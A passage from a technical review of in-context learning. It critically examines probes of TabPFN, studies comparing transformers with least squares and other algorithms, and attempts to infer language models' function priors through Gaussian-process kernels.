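In two dimensions, the model's predictions resemble those of nearest neighbours much more closely. McCarter gave every training point its own class, placed the points either at random or on a grid, and coloured the plane by predicted class. The resulting map is compared with a Voronoi diagram, which divides the plane into cells, each containing the locations closest to one training point. Single-nearest-neighbour classification produces exactly these cells.

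With one pass, version 1 divided the plane in a way McCarter calls nonsensical, with class regions broken into separate pieces. With 32 passes the regions improved markedly, and for the randomly placed points they clearly resembled the Voronoi diagram. McCarter takes this to suggest that TabPFN with averaging has learned to perform nearest-neighbour classification when each class has a single example, and says on the poster that this does not hold without ensembling.

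The observation is sound, but the training set does not fully support the explanation. When each class has one example, many methods produce the same cells. For example, a rule that assigns a query to the class with the nearest mean does so because the mean of a single point is the point itself. Telling these rules apart would require classes with several scattered examples. The Voronoi pattern is also a property of F_D, the averaged function, and hardly appears in f_{D,θ}, so one cannot attribute it to the weights alone.

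McCarter proposes that averaging helps so much because it makes the output less dependent on the order of columns and classes and reduces the variance of the estimate. In *EquiTabPFN*, Arbel, Salinas and Hutter (2025) provide direct evidence about class order. Following McCarter, they placed nine points on a regular grid, each with its own class, and predicted the class at 1,600 locations. They did this three times with the same points but numbered the classes in a different order each time. The numbering heavily changed the predicted regions for both version 1 and version 2.

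They state the missing property as an equation. Let σ be a reordering of the classes, let σ(D) be the training set with its labels reordered, and let f return one probability per class. A model that ignores class order satisfies

σ⁻¹( f_{σ(D),θ}(x) ) = f_{D,θ}(x)

for every σ, which means that reordering the labels, predicting and then undoing the reordering changes nothing. Arbel and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor must have this property if the pretraining distribution does not favour any class order, and that any deviation raises the pretraining loss. They also trained a version of TabPFN themselves and measured how often a reordering changed the predicted class on 512 synthetic tables. The errors decreased during pretraining, but slowly.

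McCarter's recurring question of whether a strange behaviour reflects the prior or an artefact has a partial answer here. Hollmann and colleagues shuffle the class labels in their synthetic tables, so the numbering of classes should be irrelevant under the prior, and any dependence on it is an approximation error. Averaging can reduce that error only gradually. Nine classes have 362,880 possible orders, whereas the version 1 wrapper has 36 distinct passes for two features and nine classes. Each pass changes several things at once, so it remains unclear how much of the improvement comes from class order and how much from lower variance in general.

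### Gene expression and images

To test whether the model works on real data of an unfamiliar kind, which simple plots cannot show, McCarter used BladderBatch, a dataset of gene activity in 57 bladder samples. It has 22,283 features and three classes: normal, biopsy and cancer. The samples were measured in five laboratory batches, and the proportions of the classes differ between batches. A model can therefore base its predictions on technical differences between batches instead of signs of disease.

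McCarter compared version 1 of TabPFN, with 32 passes, against logistic regression, a support vector machine and XGBoost, a popular method based on boosted decision trees. McCarter used default settings for all of them, reasoning that 57 samples are too few to tune safely. Across ten random splits, with 75% of the samples for training, TabPFN easily beat the support vector machine and XGBoost and almost matched logistic regression. The result was the same with only the first 1,000 genes. In a harder test, the models trained on four batches and predicted the fifth. Every method did worse, but TabPFN again came close to logistic regression and beat the other two. McCarter also checked whether TabPFN was simply predicting cancer, the most common class, and found no systematic bias towards it.

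These comparisons can detect only large differences. Each random test set has about 14 samples, so one error changes accuracy by about seven percentage points. The ten splits also reuse the same 57 samples. The lead over XGBoost is more reliable than the small gap to logistic regression.

The task is also less unusual for TabPFN than its 22,283 features suggest. Version 1 accepts at most 100 features, so the wrapper selects a subset. The 32 passes together can cover at most 3,200 genes, about 14% of the total. In each pass, the network receives a table with about 43 labelled rows and 100 columns, which is an ordinary size for TabPFN. The good result shows that the model can handle unfamiliar measurements, and also that the signs of cancer in this dataset are spread over so many genes that a subset is enough. McCarter notes that linear models tend to be sufficient for this kind of problem.

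TabPFN did less well on images. McCarter treated each pixel value as a column, giving 784 features for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The training sets had 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 images, and the test sets were the full standard sets. TabPFN was competitive with few training images but fell behind as the number grew, and in McCarter's summary it came last or second-last on these tasks. The support vector machine, which had done poorly on the cancer data, did well with the larger samples, while logistic regression did badly.

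TabPFN and logistic regression thus did well and badly on the same tasks. McCarter wonders whether they share some general behaviour and suggests pretraining a TabPFN with a hinge-type loss, as used in support vector machines. The comparison covers one gene dataset and two image datasets, and McCarter says it remains to be seen whether the similarity holds more widely. Feature selection could also explain part of the weakness on images, since a pass that uses 100 of 3,072 pixel values discards most of the picture.

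### The charge of overfitting

McCarter ran these tests partly to answer sceptics who suspected that TabPFN's scores came from overfitting to public datasets. A model that had learned only the statistical quirks of small benchmark tables should have failed on gene expression and pixels, but TabPFN did not. McCarter concludes that there is no evidence its results were "solely" due to overfitting a large network to public benchmarks.

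The evidence supports this modest conclusion. Version 1 was pretrained only on synthetic tables, so its weights could not have memorised the benchmarks. But real datasets influenced the model indirectly. Hollmann and colleagues chose the settings of their prior partly from observations on 150 real datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and tested models on them during development. They kept their 30 test datasets separate and removed any development dataset with the same numbers of rows, columns and classes as a test dataset. For one further benchmark, they used an earlier release of TabPFN to limit overfitting to the test data.

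The test datasets came from the same repository as the development datasets, so even with these precautions, the prior may suit tables of that kind better than tables from elsewhere. McCarter's experiments don't rule this out, and the poor ranking on larger image samples fits it, although images would be hard for most tabular methods. A more direct test would check whether TabPFN's lead over other methods is smaller on newly collected tables than on development datasets of similar size.

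The plots suggest that TabPFN learned more than benchmark quirks. Quirks alone would not explain why it loses confidence away from the data or why, after averaging, it divides the plane into sensible cells. McCarter describes TabPFN as having learned a simple "world model" of statistical learning from small samples. That description is generous, because the network's single-pass predictions depend on how the user numbers the classes, but the averaged functions do show some general principles that benchmark tables don't.

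### Version 2 and its fingerprints

McCarter's 2025 rerun on version 2 produced the bumpy curves, which McCarter links to the default fingerprint feature. *preprocessing*, a page of Prior Labs' code documentation, describes the feature as a hash of each row, a number computed from the row's values. If two training rows have the same hash, the code repeats the calculation until each has its own, but a query keeps its first hash. Duplicate training rows, which were indistinguishable in version 1, therefore enter the version 2 network with different values.

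Two training points are enough to show the side effect. The table now has two columns, x and the fingerprint. Each column has different values in the red and green rows, so either one separates the colours perfectly, and nothing in D indicates which one matters. A good hash changes unpredictably with the smallest change in its input, so the fingerprint jumps around as the query moves smoothly along the line. To the extent that the network uses the fingerprint, its prediction jumps too.

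This would explain the bumps, but McCarter reports no run with the fingerprint switched off, which would settle the matter. It would also mean that the bumps are specific to very small training sets, because a random column is unlikely to match the labels of fifty rows. Arbel and colleagues similarly attribute the noisy regions of version 2 to D having only nine points. They regard the dependence on class order as a problem, but not this noise in itself. This complicates black-box probing, because the small training sets that make a plot easy to interpret also mean that a detail of the wrapper can dominate the curve.

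McCarter could not repeat most of the tests on real data with version 2. Version 2 represents every cell separately, so it ran out of memory or took too long on BladderBatch and CIFAR-10. Only the MNIST test finished. The comparison with logistic regression on cancer data therefore covers only version 1.

### Parity

The re-analysis includes a new experiment on parity. The parity of a row of zeros and ones is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so 0110 has parity 0 and 0111 has parity 1. With D inputs (here D is a number, not the training set), there are 2ᴰ possible rows, and the truth table lists them all with their labels.

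Parity is demanding because simple prediction methods fail on it. Changing any single input changes the label, so the rows most similar to a query all have the opposite label. If the training set contains every row except the query, single-nearest-neighbour prediction is always wrong. No single input correlates with the label across the truth table, so a linear model has no signal to fit. A decision tree that chooses one input at a time gains nothing until it has split on every input.

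McCarter built the truth tables for 3 to 10 inputs and predicted each row separately, using a training set of all the other rows, half of them, a quarter of them, or exactly 127. The experiment compared XGBoost with version 2 using 1, 4 or 16 passes. With averaging, version 2 learned parity approximately, and its accuracy improved as the number of inputs increased. Training on half of the other rows seemed to work as well as training on all of them. With 127 training rows, accuracy rose from 7 to 9 inputs and began to fall at 10, where it still exceeded 99% even though the training set held only about 12% of the truth table.

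McCarter calls this impressive, and it does rule out several simple accounts of version 2, such as that it only averages the labels of similar rows or adds up separate effects of the inputs. It is less clear that the model has learned parity as a rule. The experiment always uses the parity of every input, so the label depends only on the total number of ones. A learner could add up the columns and copy the label of a training row with the same total, without representing odd and even.

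Such a learner would go wrong only when no training row has the same total as the query. If the training set contains all the other rows, this happens for two queries, the row of all zeros and the row of all ones. The share of unmatched queries is then 2/2ᴰ, which halves with each additional input. McCarter also describes an improvement that is exponential in the number of inputs. For 127 training rows chosen at random, the expected shares of unmatched queries are as follows.

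| Inputs | Rows in truth table | Share of table used for training | Queries with no matching total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 99% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 256 | 50% | 0.83% |
| 9 | 512 | 25% | 0.74% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 12% | 0.81% |

The share of unmatched queries falls until there are 9 inputs and rises slightly at 10, as McCarter's error rate does. At 10 inputs, the learner would be right more than 99% of the time even if it got every unmatched query wrong. Counting ones is therefore enough to explain the reported pattern, though this agreement does not prove that version 2 does so. It would still be an achievement for a general-purpose model to discover from 127 examples that the total matters and that neighbouring totals have opposite labels.

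A different training set could separate the two explanations. If the label were the parity of only five of the ten inputs, the total number of ones would no longer determine the label. A learner with a real concept of parity could in principle still succeed, since 127 examples are more than enough to rule out nearly all of the 1,024 possible choices of relevant inputs. It would also help to remove every row with exactly five ones from the training set and use those rows as queries, because the learner could not copy the label from a row with the same total.

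The result is surprising given version 1's failure on alternating labels, because parity also alternates as the number of ones increases. But the two experiments used different models and differed in their use of averaging. The tasks also differed, since a new row with five ones usually has the same total as many training rows, whereas continuing a pattern along a line requires predictions where there are no examples.

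### Reruns on later versions

Besides McCarter's own rerun, the nine-point experiment by Arbel and colleagues partly repeats the probes on versions 1 and 2. No one appears to have published a repetition of the full set on version 2.5 or later. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes that version 3 went back to representing each row as a unit, so the version 2 results may not carry over to it.

Anyone who reruns the plots will still have to account for the wrapper, because Prior Labs lists the fingerprint as a default even in version 3.5, which has dropped much of the other preprocessing. The fingerprint has its own setting, so a researcher can plot the two-point curve with and without it to see how much of the bumpiness it causes.

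## How can one test whether a model behaves like a known learning algorithm?

McCarter judged by eye that TabPFN's averaged class regions resemble the cells of a nearest-neighbour classifier. To measure such a resemblance, a researcher first chooses a distribution of training sets, a distribution of queries and a list of reference learners. They then draw many training sets, give each one to the model and to every reference learner, and collect predictions at the same queries. For each reference learner, they average the squared differences between its predictions and the model's. The learner with the smallest average describes the model best of those on the list, but it may still describe it badly, so the size of the difference matters as well as the ranking.

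In most of these tests, experimenters train their own small transformers on random regression problems, so there is no wrapper and they can often work out what an ideal predictor would do.

### Two measures of agreement

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, defined two measures of how closely learners agree. Let A(D)(x) be the prediction of learner A at query x, given the training set D. For a trained model, this is f_{D,θ}(x). The squared prediction difference between learners A and B is

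SPD(A, B) = E[ (A(D)(x) − B(D)(x))² ]

where the average runs over random training sets and queries. The measure needs only outputs, so it applies to any pair of learners.

The implicit linear weight difference compares the coefficients of the fitted functions. For one training set D, collect A's predictions at many queries x₁, …, x_m and fit a linear function to them:

ŵ_A = argmin_w Σᵢ ( A(D)(xᵢ) − w·xᵢ )²

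The labels in this regression are A's own predictions, so ŵ_A describes the function that A fitted, whether or not that function is correct. After the same step for B, the measure is

ILWD(A, B) = E[ ‖ŵ_A − ŵ_B‖² ]

SPD and ILWD are equal when both learners return linear functions and the queries come from a standard normal distribution, because the average of (u·x)² over such queries is ‖u‖², where u is the difference between the learners' weight vectors. If B is linear and A is not, SPD exceeds ILWD by the mean squared error of the best linear fit to A. A gap between the two measures is therefore evidence that the model's fitted functions are not linear.

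### The choice of queries

An example with two training points shows how much a comparison between learning algorithms depends on the queries. Let D = {(−1, −1), (1, 1)}. Least squares fits a line through the origin with slope Σxy/Σx² = 2/2 = 1. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 fits the same kind of line but adds 1 to the denominator, so its slope is 2/3. Single-nearest-neighbour prediction gives −1 left of zero and 1 right of it. The squared differences between their predictions are as follows.

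| Queries | Least squares and nearest neighbour | Least squares and ridge | Ridge and nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| ±1.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| ±3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Least squares and nearest neighbour agree at ±1 because both reproduce the training labels. Queries at those points alone cannot show whether a model that matches both is fitting a line or copying the closest label. At ±3, the squared difference between the two methods' predictions is 4. Ridge regression and nearest neighbour agree at ±1.5, where the ridge prediction equals the nearest label.

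The weight measure also depends on the queries. With queries only at ±3, the nearest-neighbour predictions lie exactly on a line of slope 1/3, so they look like the output of a linear learner. With queries at both ±1 and ±3, the best line through the predictions has slope 0.4, and the SPD from least squares is 2. Of this, 1.8 comes from the difference in slope and 0.2 from the predictions not lying on a line.

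The choice of distance measure can also make different algorithms look the same. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares fitted weights by cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of a weight vector but not its length. In this example, it would rate ridge regression and least squares as identical.

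The training sets matter as much as the queries. If D had 100 points instead of two, all at ±1 on the same line, the ridge slope would be 100/101, and only very distant queries would distinguish ridge regression from least squares. Small training sets that leave several functions possible are more informative, because each learner's predictions then depend on its inductive bias.

### Linear functions of 20 variables

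Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) founded this line of work with *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters to predict linear functions of 20 variables, y = w·x. Each training sequence had a new weight vector w and new inputs, all drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 sequences each, so it covered 32 million different functions. They then tested the network on new functions and compared it with least squares, nearest neighbours and an averaging rule that estimates w as the mean of yᵢxᵢ. They divided the squared error by 20, so a learner that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

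With no noise, 20 examples determine the 20 weights, and the error of least squares falls to zero. The network's error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. With fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many functions fit the data. Least squares picks the one with the smallest weights, which gives an expected error of 1 − k/20 for k examples. The network performed comparably here as well, while nearest neighbours and the averaging rule did far worse.

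Garg and colleagues also examined individual fitted functions by holding the training set fixed and moving the query outwards from the origin in a random direction. The predictions stayed close to the correct line as long as the query was not much further out than typical pretraining inputs. With only 10 examples, the predictions followed the line given by least squares. The direction in which the prediction rose fastest also lined up almost perfectly with the least-squares weights.

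Garg and colleagues tested whether the network could have achieved its low error by storing the weight vectors from pretraining and retrieving the one that best fits D. To estimate the error of this method, they drew 32 million random vectors and found the closest one to each of a set of new target vectors. The average error was 0.216, more than 300 times the network's error at 40 examples. Random vectors in 20 dimensions are so far apart that even 32 million leave large gaps. The researchers also pretrained a network on only 10,000 different weight vectors. Retrieval would then give an error of about 0.5, but this network's error was close to the original network's.

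The check rules out retrieval of a single stored function, but not a blend of many stored vectors, since a suitable blend can equal any target vector. But finding the right blend for a new training set amounts to solving the regression problem, so a network that did this would still be learning from D.

### Altered training sets

Many algorithms could achieve low error on familiar data. Garg and colleagues therefore changed the training sets and queries in ways that affect different algorithms differently, without training the network further.

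In one of their first tests, Garg and colleagues gave every example in D the same pattern of positive and negative coordinates but left the query unrestricted. The query matches that pattern only about once in a million draws, so even its nearest neighbours almost always lie in a different region of the space. A nearest-neighbour method would do badly, but the network's error was 0.062 at 20 examples and 0.004 at 40. Garg and colleagues conclude that the network does not rely on a variant of nearest-neighbour search. They also describe it as unaffected by the mismatch, which is too generous, because its error was about three times the usual level at 20 examples and seven times at 40.

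In another test, Garg and colleagues drew all inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace and rescaled them to keep their usual average length, which doubles their variance within the subspace. Ten examples are then enough in principle to predict correctly, and the network's error was 0.036 with 10 examples and 0.0014 with 20. This rules out the averaging rule, which, given many examples, would predict twice the correct value and have an error of 1, no better than always predicting zero. The network must correct for correlations between the inputs, as least squares does.

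Noisy labels distinguish least squares from methods that guard against noise. When there are as many examples as variables, here 20, least squares fits every label exactly, including the noise, and may need very large weights to do so. Its error therefore rises to a peak near 20 examples and then falls, a pattern known as double descent. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty largely avoids the peak. The network's error also showed double descent and closely matched that of least squares, except near 20 examples. The network therefore did not apply the best penalty for noisy data, which is unsurprising because its pretraining data had no noise.

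Scaling revealed the clearest failures. The errors below are for 40 examples, where least squares has an error of zero at every scale.

| Factor | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights multiplied | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs multiplied | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

The network stays fairly accurate when the weights are larger or smaller, but not when the inputs are three times too large or too small. When Garg and colleagues shrank only the query, even by a factor of 16, the error hardly increased, so the trouble with small inputs seems to come from the scale of the examples in D.

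The network also did worse than least squares when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. It did as well up to 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling. Ridge regression and a few steps of gradient descent have the same weakness, because both are slow to recover weights in directions where the inputs hardly vary. The results on the altered training sets thus rule out nearest neighbours, the averaging rule and exact least squares as general descriptions of the network.

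In the study's other networks, the best match depended on the pretraining data. A network pretrained on functions with only three non-zero weights had an error of 0.09 at 10 examples, close to the 0.08 of the lasso, a regression method that favours zero weights, and better than least squares. For small decision trees, no reference learner had an error close to the network's. With 100 examples, the network's error was 0.12, while XGBoost's was 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees use. Here the comparison rules out some algorithms without identifying one that the network matches.

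### From equal errors to equal predictions

Garg and colleagues mostly compared errors, but learners with equal errors can still disagree, for example if one predicts too high where the other predicts too low. Squared prediction difference (SPD) measures this disagreement directly. Akyürek and colleagues applied it to a 16-layer transformer pretrained on noiseless linear functions of eight variables. Their reference learners included two kinds of nearest-neighbour prediction, ridge regression with several penalties, one step of gradient descent on all the examples together, and one pass of gradient descent through the examples, updating after each.

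Least squares matched the network best, with both SPD and ILWD below 0.01 for almost any number of examples, after division by the number of variables. The match held with fewer than eight examples, when many sets of weights fit D perfectly and least squares returns the smallest. These cases are the most informative, since with more examples any method that finds the exact solution gives the same predictions.

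They then added noise with variance σ² to the labels and drew the true weights from a normal distribution with variance τ². Under these assumptions, the posterior predictive mean is the prediction of ridge regression with penalty

λ = σ²/τ²

This test is stronger than searching for the best-fitting penalty, because theory determines the penalty in advance. At every tested combination of noise and weight variance, the ridge penalty that best matched the network was the one given by the formula. As the noise approaches zero, so does the penalty, and ridge regression becomes least squares, which makes the noiseless result the limiting case of the same rule.

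The best match also depended on the network's depth. In noiseless problems with too few examples to determine the weights, one-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues call these changes "algorithmic phase transitions". However, they acknowledge that a single gradient step, though the closest of the algorithms compared, was not a good match for the one-layer network.

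They also examined the hidden layers of a network for four-variable problems to test whether it computes its answer the way these algorithms do. They could recover the sum of yᵢxᵢ, which both gradient descent and ridge regression use, at around layer 7, and the least-squares weights at around layer 12. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out steps of gradient descent or of an exact method for ridge regression. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction for the exact least-squares solution to a simple regression task. Such proofs make an algorithm a plausible candidate for what a trained model does, but training might not find it. According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), it remains unclear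 whether conclusions about algorithms learned in simplified settings carry over to standard transformers.

### Where the match with least squares breaks down

Later studies have confirmed that these networks come close to least squares on familiar problems, but have also found limits to the match, one of which is precision. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the squared error of transformers levels off at about 10⁻⁵ even when the examples fully determine the answer. Simple algorithms such as gradient descent reach errors about a billion times smaller. The transformers also had difficulty learning to multiply precisely. An error of 10⁻⁵ is negligible for most predictions, but it counts against the idea that the network carries out the textbook calculation.

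Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, also report that least squares is several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer once the examples outnumber the variables. But their ridge baseline was far less accurate than least squares in that range too, so this gap alone does not distinguish the transformer from ridge regression.

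The main experiment by Hill and colleagues reverses the subspace test of Garg and colleagues. Garg's network was pretrained on inputs from the full 20-dimensional space and coped with test inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace. Hill and colleagues pretrained a network only on inputs from one 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from outside that subspace. The network performed much worse on the unfamiliar inputs, whereas least squares works equally well on both kinds of input. They also tested whether the network was instead applying least squares to the part of each input that lies in the familiar subspace and ignoring the rest, but its errors did not match that rule when they gradually mixed unfamiliar directions into the inputs.

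This experiment refutes the claim that the network learned least squares as a general formula. It is weaker evidence against the view that pretraining approximates a posterior predictive distribution, because inputs outside the subspace have zero probability under the pretraining distribution, so the theory does not specify an ideal prediction for them.

This failure is easy to see in one-dimensional problems. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 small transformers on functions of the form ax + b. Every network's predictions stayed between an upper and a lower limit, which they call "boundary values", however steep the line in D. These limits were often near the largest and smallest values in pretraining. A wider pretraining range moved the limits outwards but made the network less precise.

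A network can be more accurate than nearest neighbours on the pretraining distribution but less accurate on a wider one. When Naim and colleagues drew a and b from the pretraining distribution, a 12-layer network had a squared error of 0.0, against 0.03 for an average of the three nearest neighbours. When they made that distribution ten times as wide, the network's error rose to 73.5, but the nearest-neighbour error rose only to 4.0. Least squares remains exact in both cases. They conclude that none of their networks uses linear regression. The results rule out a method that works at every scale, but they don't rule out a network that approximates least squares over a limited range of values, which would fail in much the same way.

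### New rivals

Adding a reference learner can also change the conclusion. Gradient descent was the leading explanation for in-context regression until Fu and colleagues added iterative Newton, which reaches the least-squares solution in far fewer steps. Both methods eventually give the least-squares predictions, so the network's final output cannot be used to distinguish them. Fu and colleagues therefore trained a separate readout for each layer and compared its predictions with successive steps of the two algorithms. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, while matching some layers would take hundreds of gradient descent steps. The comparison favours Newton's method, but it requires access to the hidden layers.

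Unusual training sets can separate learners without such access. Zhang and colleagues, among others, have shown theoretically that pretraining one-layer networks with a simplified form of attention produces a version of a single gradient step. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) compared standard transformers with that step and with least squares on training sets altered to mislead a particular learner. The standard transformers responded differently from both. Larger transformers that differed only in their random starting weights also responded differently from one another, despite being about equally accurate on ordinary data, so a match found for one may not hold for another.

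Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, added a rival based on memory. They pretrained transformers on a limited number of functions and compared them with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor, M, assumes that the function behind D is one of those used in pretraining and averages over them according to how well they fit. The generalising predictor, G, assumes that it is a new draw from the distribution that produced those functions. For linear regression, G is ridge regression. If h is the network and d is a measure of distance between predictions, their score is

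½ ( 1 + ( d(h, G) − d(h, M) ) / d(G, M) )

which is 0 for a network identical to G and 1 for one identical to M.

The networks behaved like M when pretrained on few functions and like G when pretrained on many. At intermediate numbers, they first resembled G and then moved towards M as pretraining continued. A network halfway between the two predictors and one far from both can have the same score of ½, so the score alone does not establish a good match. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also tested a weighted average of M and G. A formula with three free parameters set their relative contributions from the number of functions and the length of pretraining. This combination accounted for the networks' regression predictions with an average R² of 0.97, without access to the networks' weights.

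This result qualifies the memorisation check by Garg and colleagues, which shows that one network, pretrained on millions of functions, did not work by retrieving a single stored function. The same architecture can rely on memory when pretraining uses fewer functions or lasts longer. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) also finds a shift from memorising to generalising in linear regression as the number of pretraining functions grows, and finds that with 32 functions the generalisation is temporary. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) likewise finds that on sequences from random Markov chains, a transformer's behaviour matches one of four Bayesian predictors, depending on the variety of the pretraining data and the stage of training.

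Any match between a model and a known algorithm is thus relative to the training sets, queries and rival algorithms that a researcher has tried. On noiseless linear problems with inputs of the usual scale, the network of Garg and colleagues predicts almost as accurately as least squares and far more accurately than nearest neighbours or the averaging rule. With inputs three times as large, least squares no longer describes the network well, and no other algorithm in the study has been shown to do so.

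## Can the model's assumptions about functions be recovered from its predictions?

Comparing a model with a list of algorithms can at best identify one algorithm on the list. A more flexible approach is to ask which prior over functions would lead an ideal learner to make the same predictions as the model. Researchers mostly search among Gaussian processes, because these priors cover functions from very smooth to very jagged, and the ideal prediction under each prior has an exact formula.

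### Gaussian processes and their kernels

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A mean (usually zero) and a covariance for every pair of inputs therefore define the whole process. The formula for the covariance is the kernel. Two common kernels depend only on the distance δ between the inputs:

squared exponential: k(δ) = σ_f² exp( −δ² / 2ℓ² )

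Matérn ½: k(δ) = σ_f² exp( −δ / ℓ )

Here σ_f² is the variance of the function's values, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be before their values become nearly unrelated. With ℓ = 1, values at inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.995 under the squared exponential kernel and 0.905 under the Matérn ½. This short-range difference makes Matérn ½ functions jagged. They are continuous but have no slope at any point, whereas squared exponential functions have derivatives of every order. Other Matérn kernels, such as 1½ and 2½, are between the two in smoothness.

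Suppose each label is the function's value plus normal noise with variance σ². Let K hold the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k* the kernel values between the query and each training input, and y the training labels. Given D, the label at the query has a normal distribution with

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = σ_f² + σ² − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The kernel affects both the predicted mean and the uncertainty of the prediction. With σ_f² = 1, σ² = 0.1, ℓ = 1 and a single example with label 1 at x = 0, the squared exponential kernel predicts 0.80 at x = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.63. The Matérn ½ kernel predicts 0.55 at the same point, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

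If researchers knew that a learner was a Gaussian process, they could recover its kernel, up to a constant factor, by giving it a single example and plotting its predictions as the query moves away from that example. If they don't know what type of learner it is, they can only determine which candidate kernel best fits its predictions.

### Language models on functions with known kernels

In their fixed design, Akata and colleagues use squared exponential and Matérn ½ kernels, each with length scales of 1 and 8. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 29, and the function values and the noise each have a variance of 0.001. In the prompt, the researchers tell the language model that it is a number predictor, list the examples as pairs of X and Y, and ask for only the next Y. The main results come from the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-3, a family of open-weight models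 from Alibaba.

The models' errors fell as the number of examples grew. They generally approached those of Gaussian process regression and stayed well below the expected error of single-nearest-neighbour prediction. The two larger models did better than the smallest but hardly differed from each other. Other model families did worse. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter model occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour error, and the Mistral models did very poorly.

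Akata and colleagues take the gap between the models' error and the nearest-neighbour error as a sign that the models do more than recall earlier examples. This is a weak test because of the variances they chose for the function and the noise, 0.001 each. Nearest-neighbour prediction copies the noise in the closest label, so even with a training example right next to the query, its squared error averages 0.002, half from the copied noise and half from the noise in the query's own label. A predictor that always answered zero would have the same average squared error. Its mean absolute error would be about 0.036, compared with 0.025 for a predictor that knew the true function. A model could therefore match or beat the nearest-neighbour error at every number of examples without learning anything about the function. It is better evidence that the models' error approaches the Gaussian process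 curve, at least on smooth functions with a long length scale, where the examples contain enough information to do clearly better than always predicting zero.

For kernels with the short length scale, the language models had lower errors than the Gaussian process after a few examples. No learner can on average beat a Gaussian process with exactly the right settings, so either chance played a part or the baseline was not quite optimal. In four dimensions, two random inputs are typically about 24 apart, where the smoothest kernel gives a correlation of about 0.01. Most examples therefore carry almost no information about the query, and an answer near zero is close to the best available. This makes it less impressive than the researchers suggest that they found no noticeable difference in error between one-dimensional and four-dimensional problems.

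### Why wide distributions win

To find out which functions the language models favour, Akata and colleagues gave the same examples to Gaussian processes with various kernels. They computed the log density each process assigned to the language model's answer, and took the kernel with the highest average log density as an approximation of the model's inductive bias.

On one-dimensional problems, answers from all three Qwen-3 models were most likely under the Matérn ½ kernel and least likely under the squared exponential, even when the true function came from the squared exponential. Their answers were most likely under the Matérn 1½ kernel in two dimensions, and under the squared exponential in three and four. The researchers suggest that the models are biased towards rough functions in low dimensions and smooth ones in high dimensions, whereas people seem to favour smooth, predictable functions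 in both.

However, the log density depends on the width of a distribution as well as the position of its centre. Suppose an answer lies 0.3 from the mean under both of two kernels, so that neither predicts it better. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the log density is

−ln s − ½ ln(2π) − 0.3² / 2s²

This is about −3.1 for s = 0.1 and −0.4 for s = 0.5. The wider distribution scores much higher, and the narrower one would score higher only for answers within about 0.18 of the mean. Rough kernels produce wide distributions because even a nearby example leaves much uncertainty about the query. With 50 evenly spaced examples and the settings used for scoring, the standard deviation halfway between two examples is about 0.2 for the Matérn ½ kernel and 0.03 for the squared exponential.

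Width also affected the control by Akata and colleagues, in which a true squared exponential learner was classified as rough, but it cannot be the only cause of this mistake. A Gaussian process's mean prediction lies exactly at the centre of its own distribution, where a narrow distribution has the higher density. The correct kernel should therefore have scored highest if the predicting and scoring processes had identical settings, so some setting must have differed. It may have been the kernel variance, which was 1 for the scoring processes but 0.001 for the functions. Researchers should first run a test of this kind on a learner for which they already know the correct answer, because such a control can reveal an error in the method even when its cause is unknown.

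The researchers' correction adds the same extra variance τ², estimated from all the answers and kernels together, to every predictive distribution, which makes their widths more similar. In the example above, τ = 0.5 changes the two log densities to −0.42 and −0.66, so the wide distribution goes from leading by 2.7 to trailing by 0.24. The correction reduces the effect of width but doesn't remove it. After the correction, the language models' answers were more likely under smoother kernels in some cases, although among squared exponential kernels they still fitted short length scales best. A natural next check would be to apply the corrected score to the Gaussian processes with known kernels.

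The width of the scoring distributions may also explain the apparent preference for smooth functions in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers have an average log density of −0.75 under the squared exponential kernel and −0.88 under the Matérn ½. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has a log density of −0.92 at its centre. If every answer lay close to the centre, the two averages would correspond to standard deviations of 0.84 and 0.96. Function values have a standard deviation of 1 under the scoring processes, whereas the real labels vary by about 0.045, so almost any sensible answer is near the centre. The smoothest kernel would then score highest because its distribution is the narrowest.

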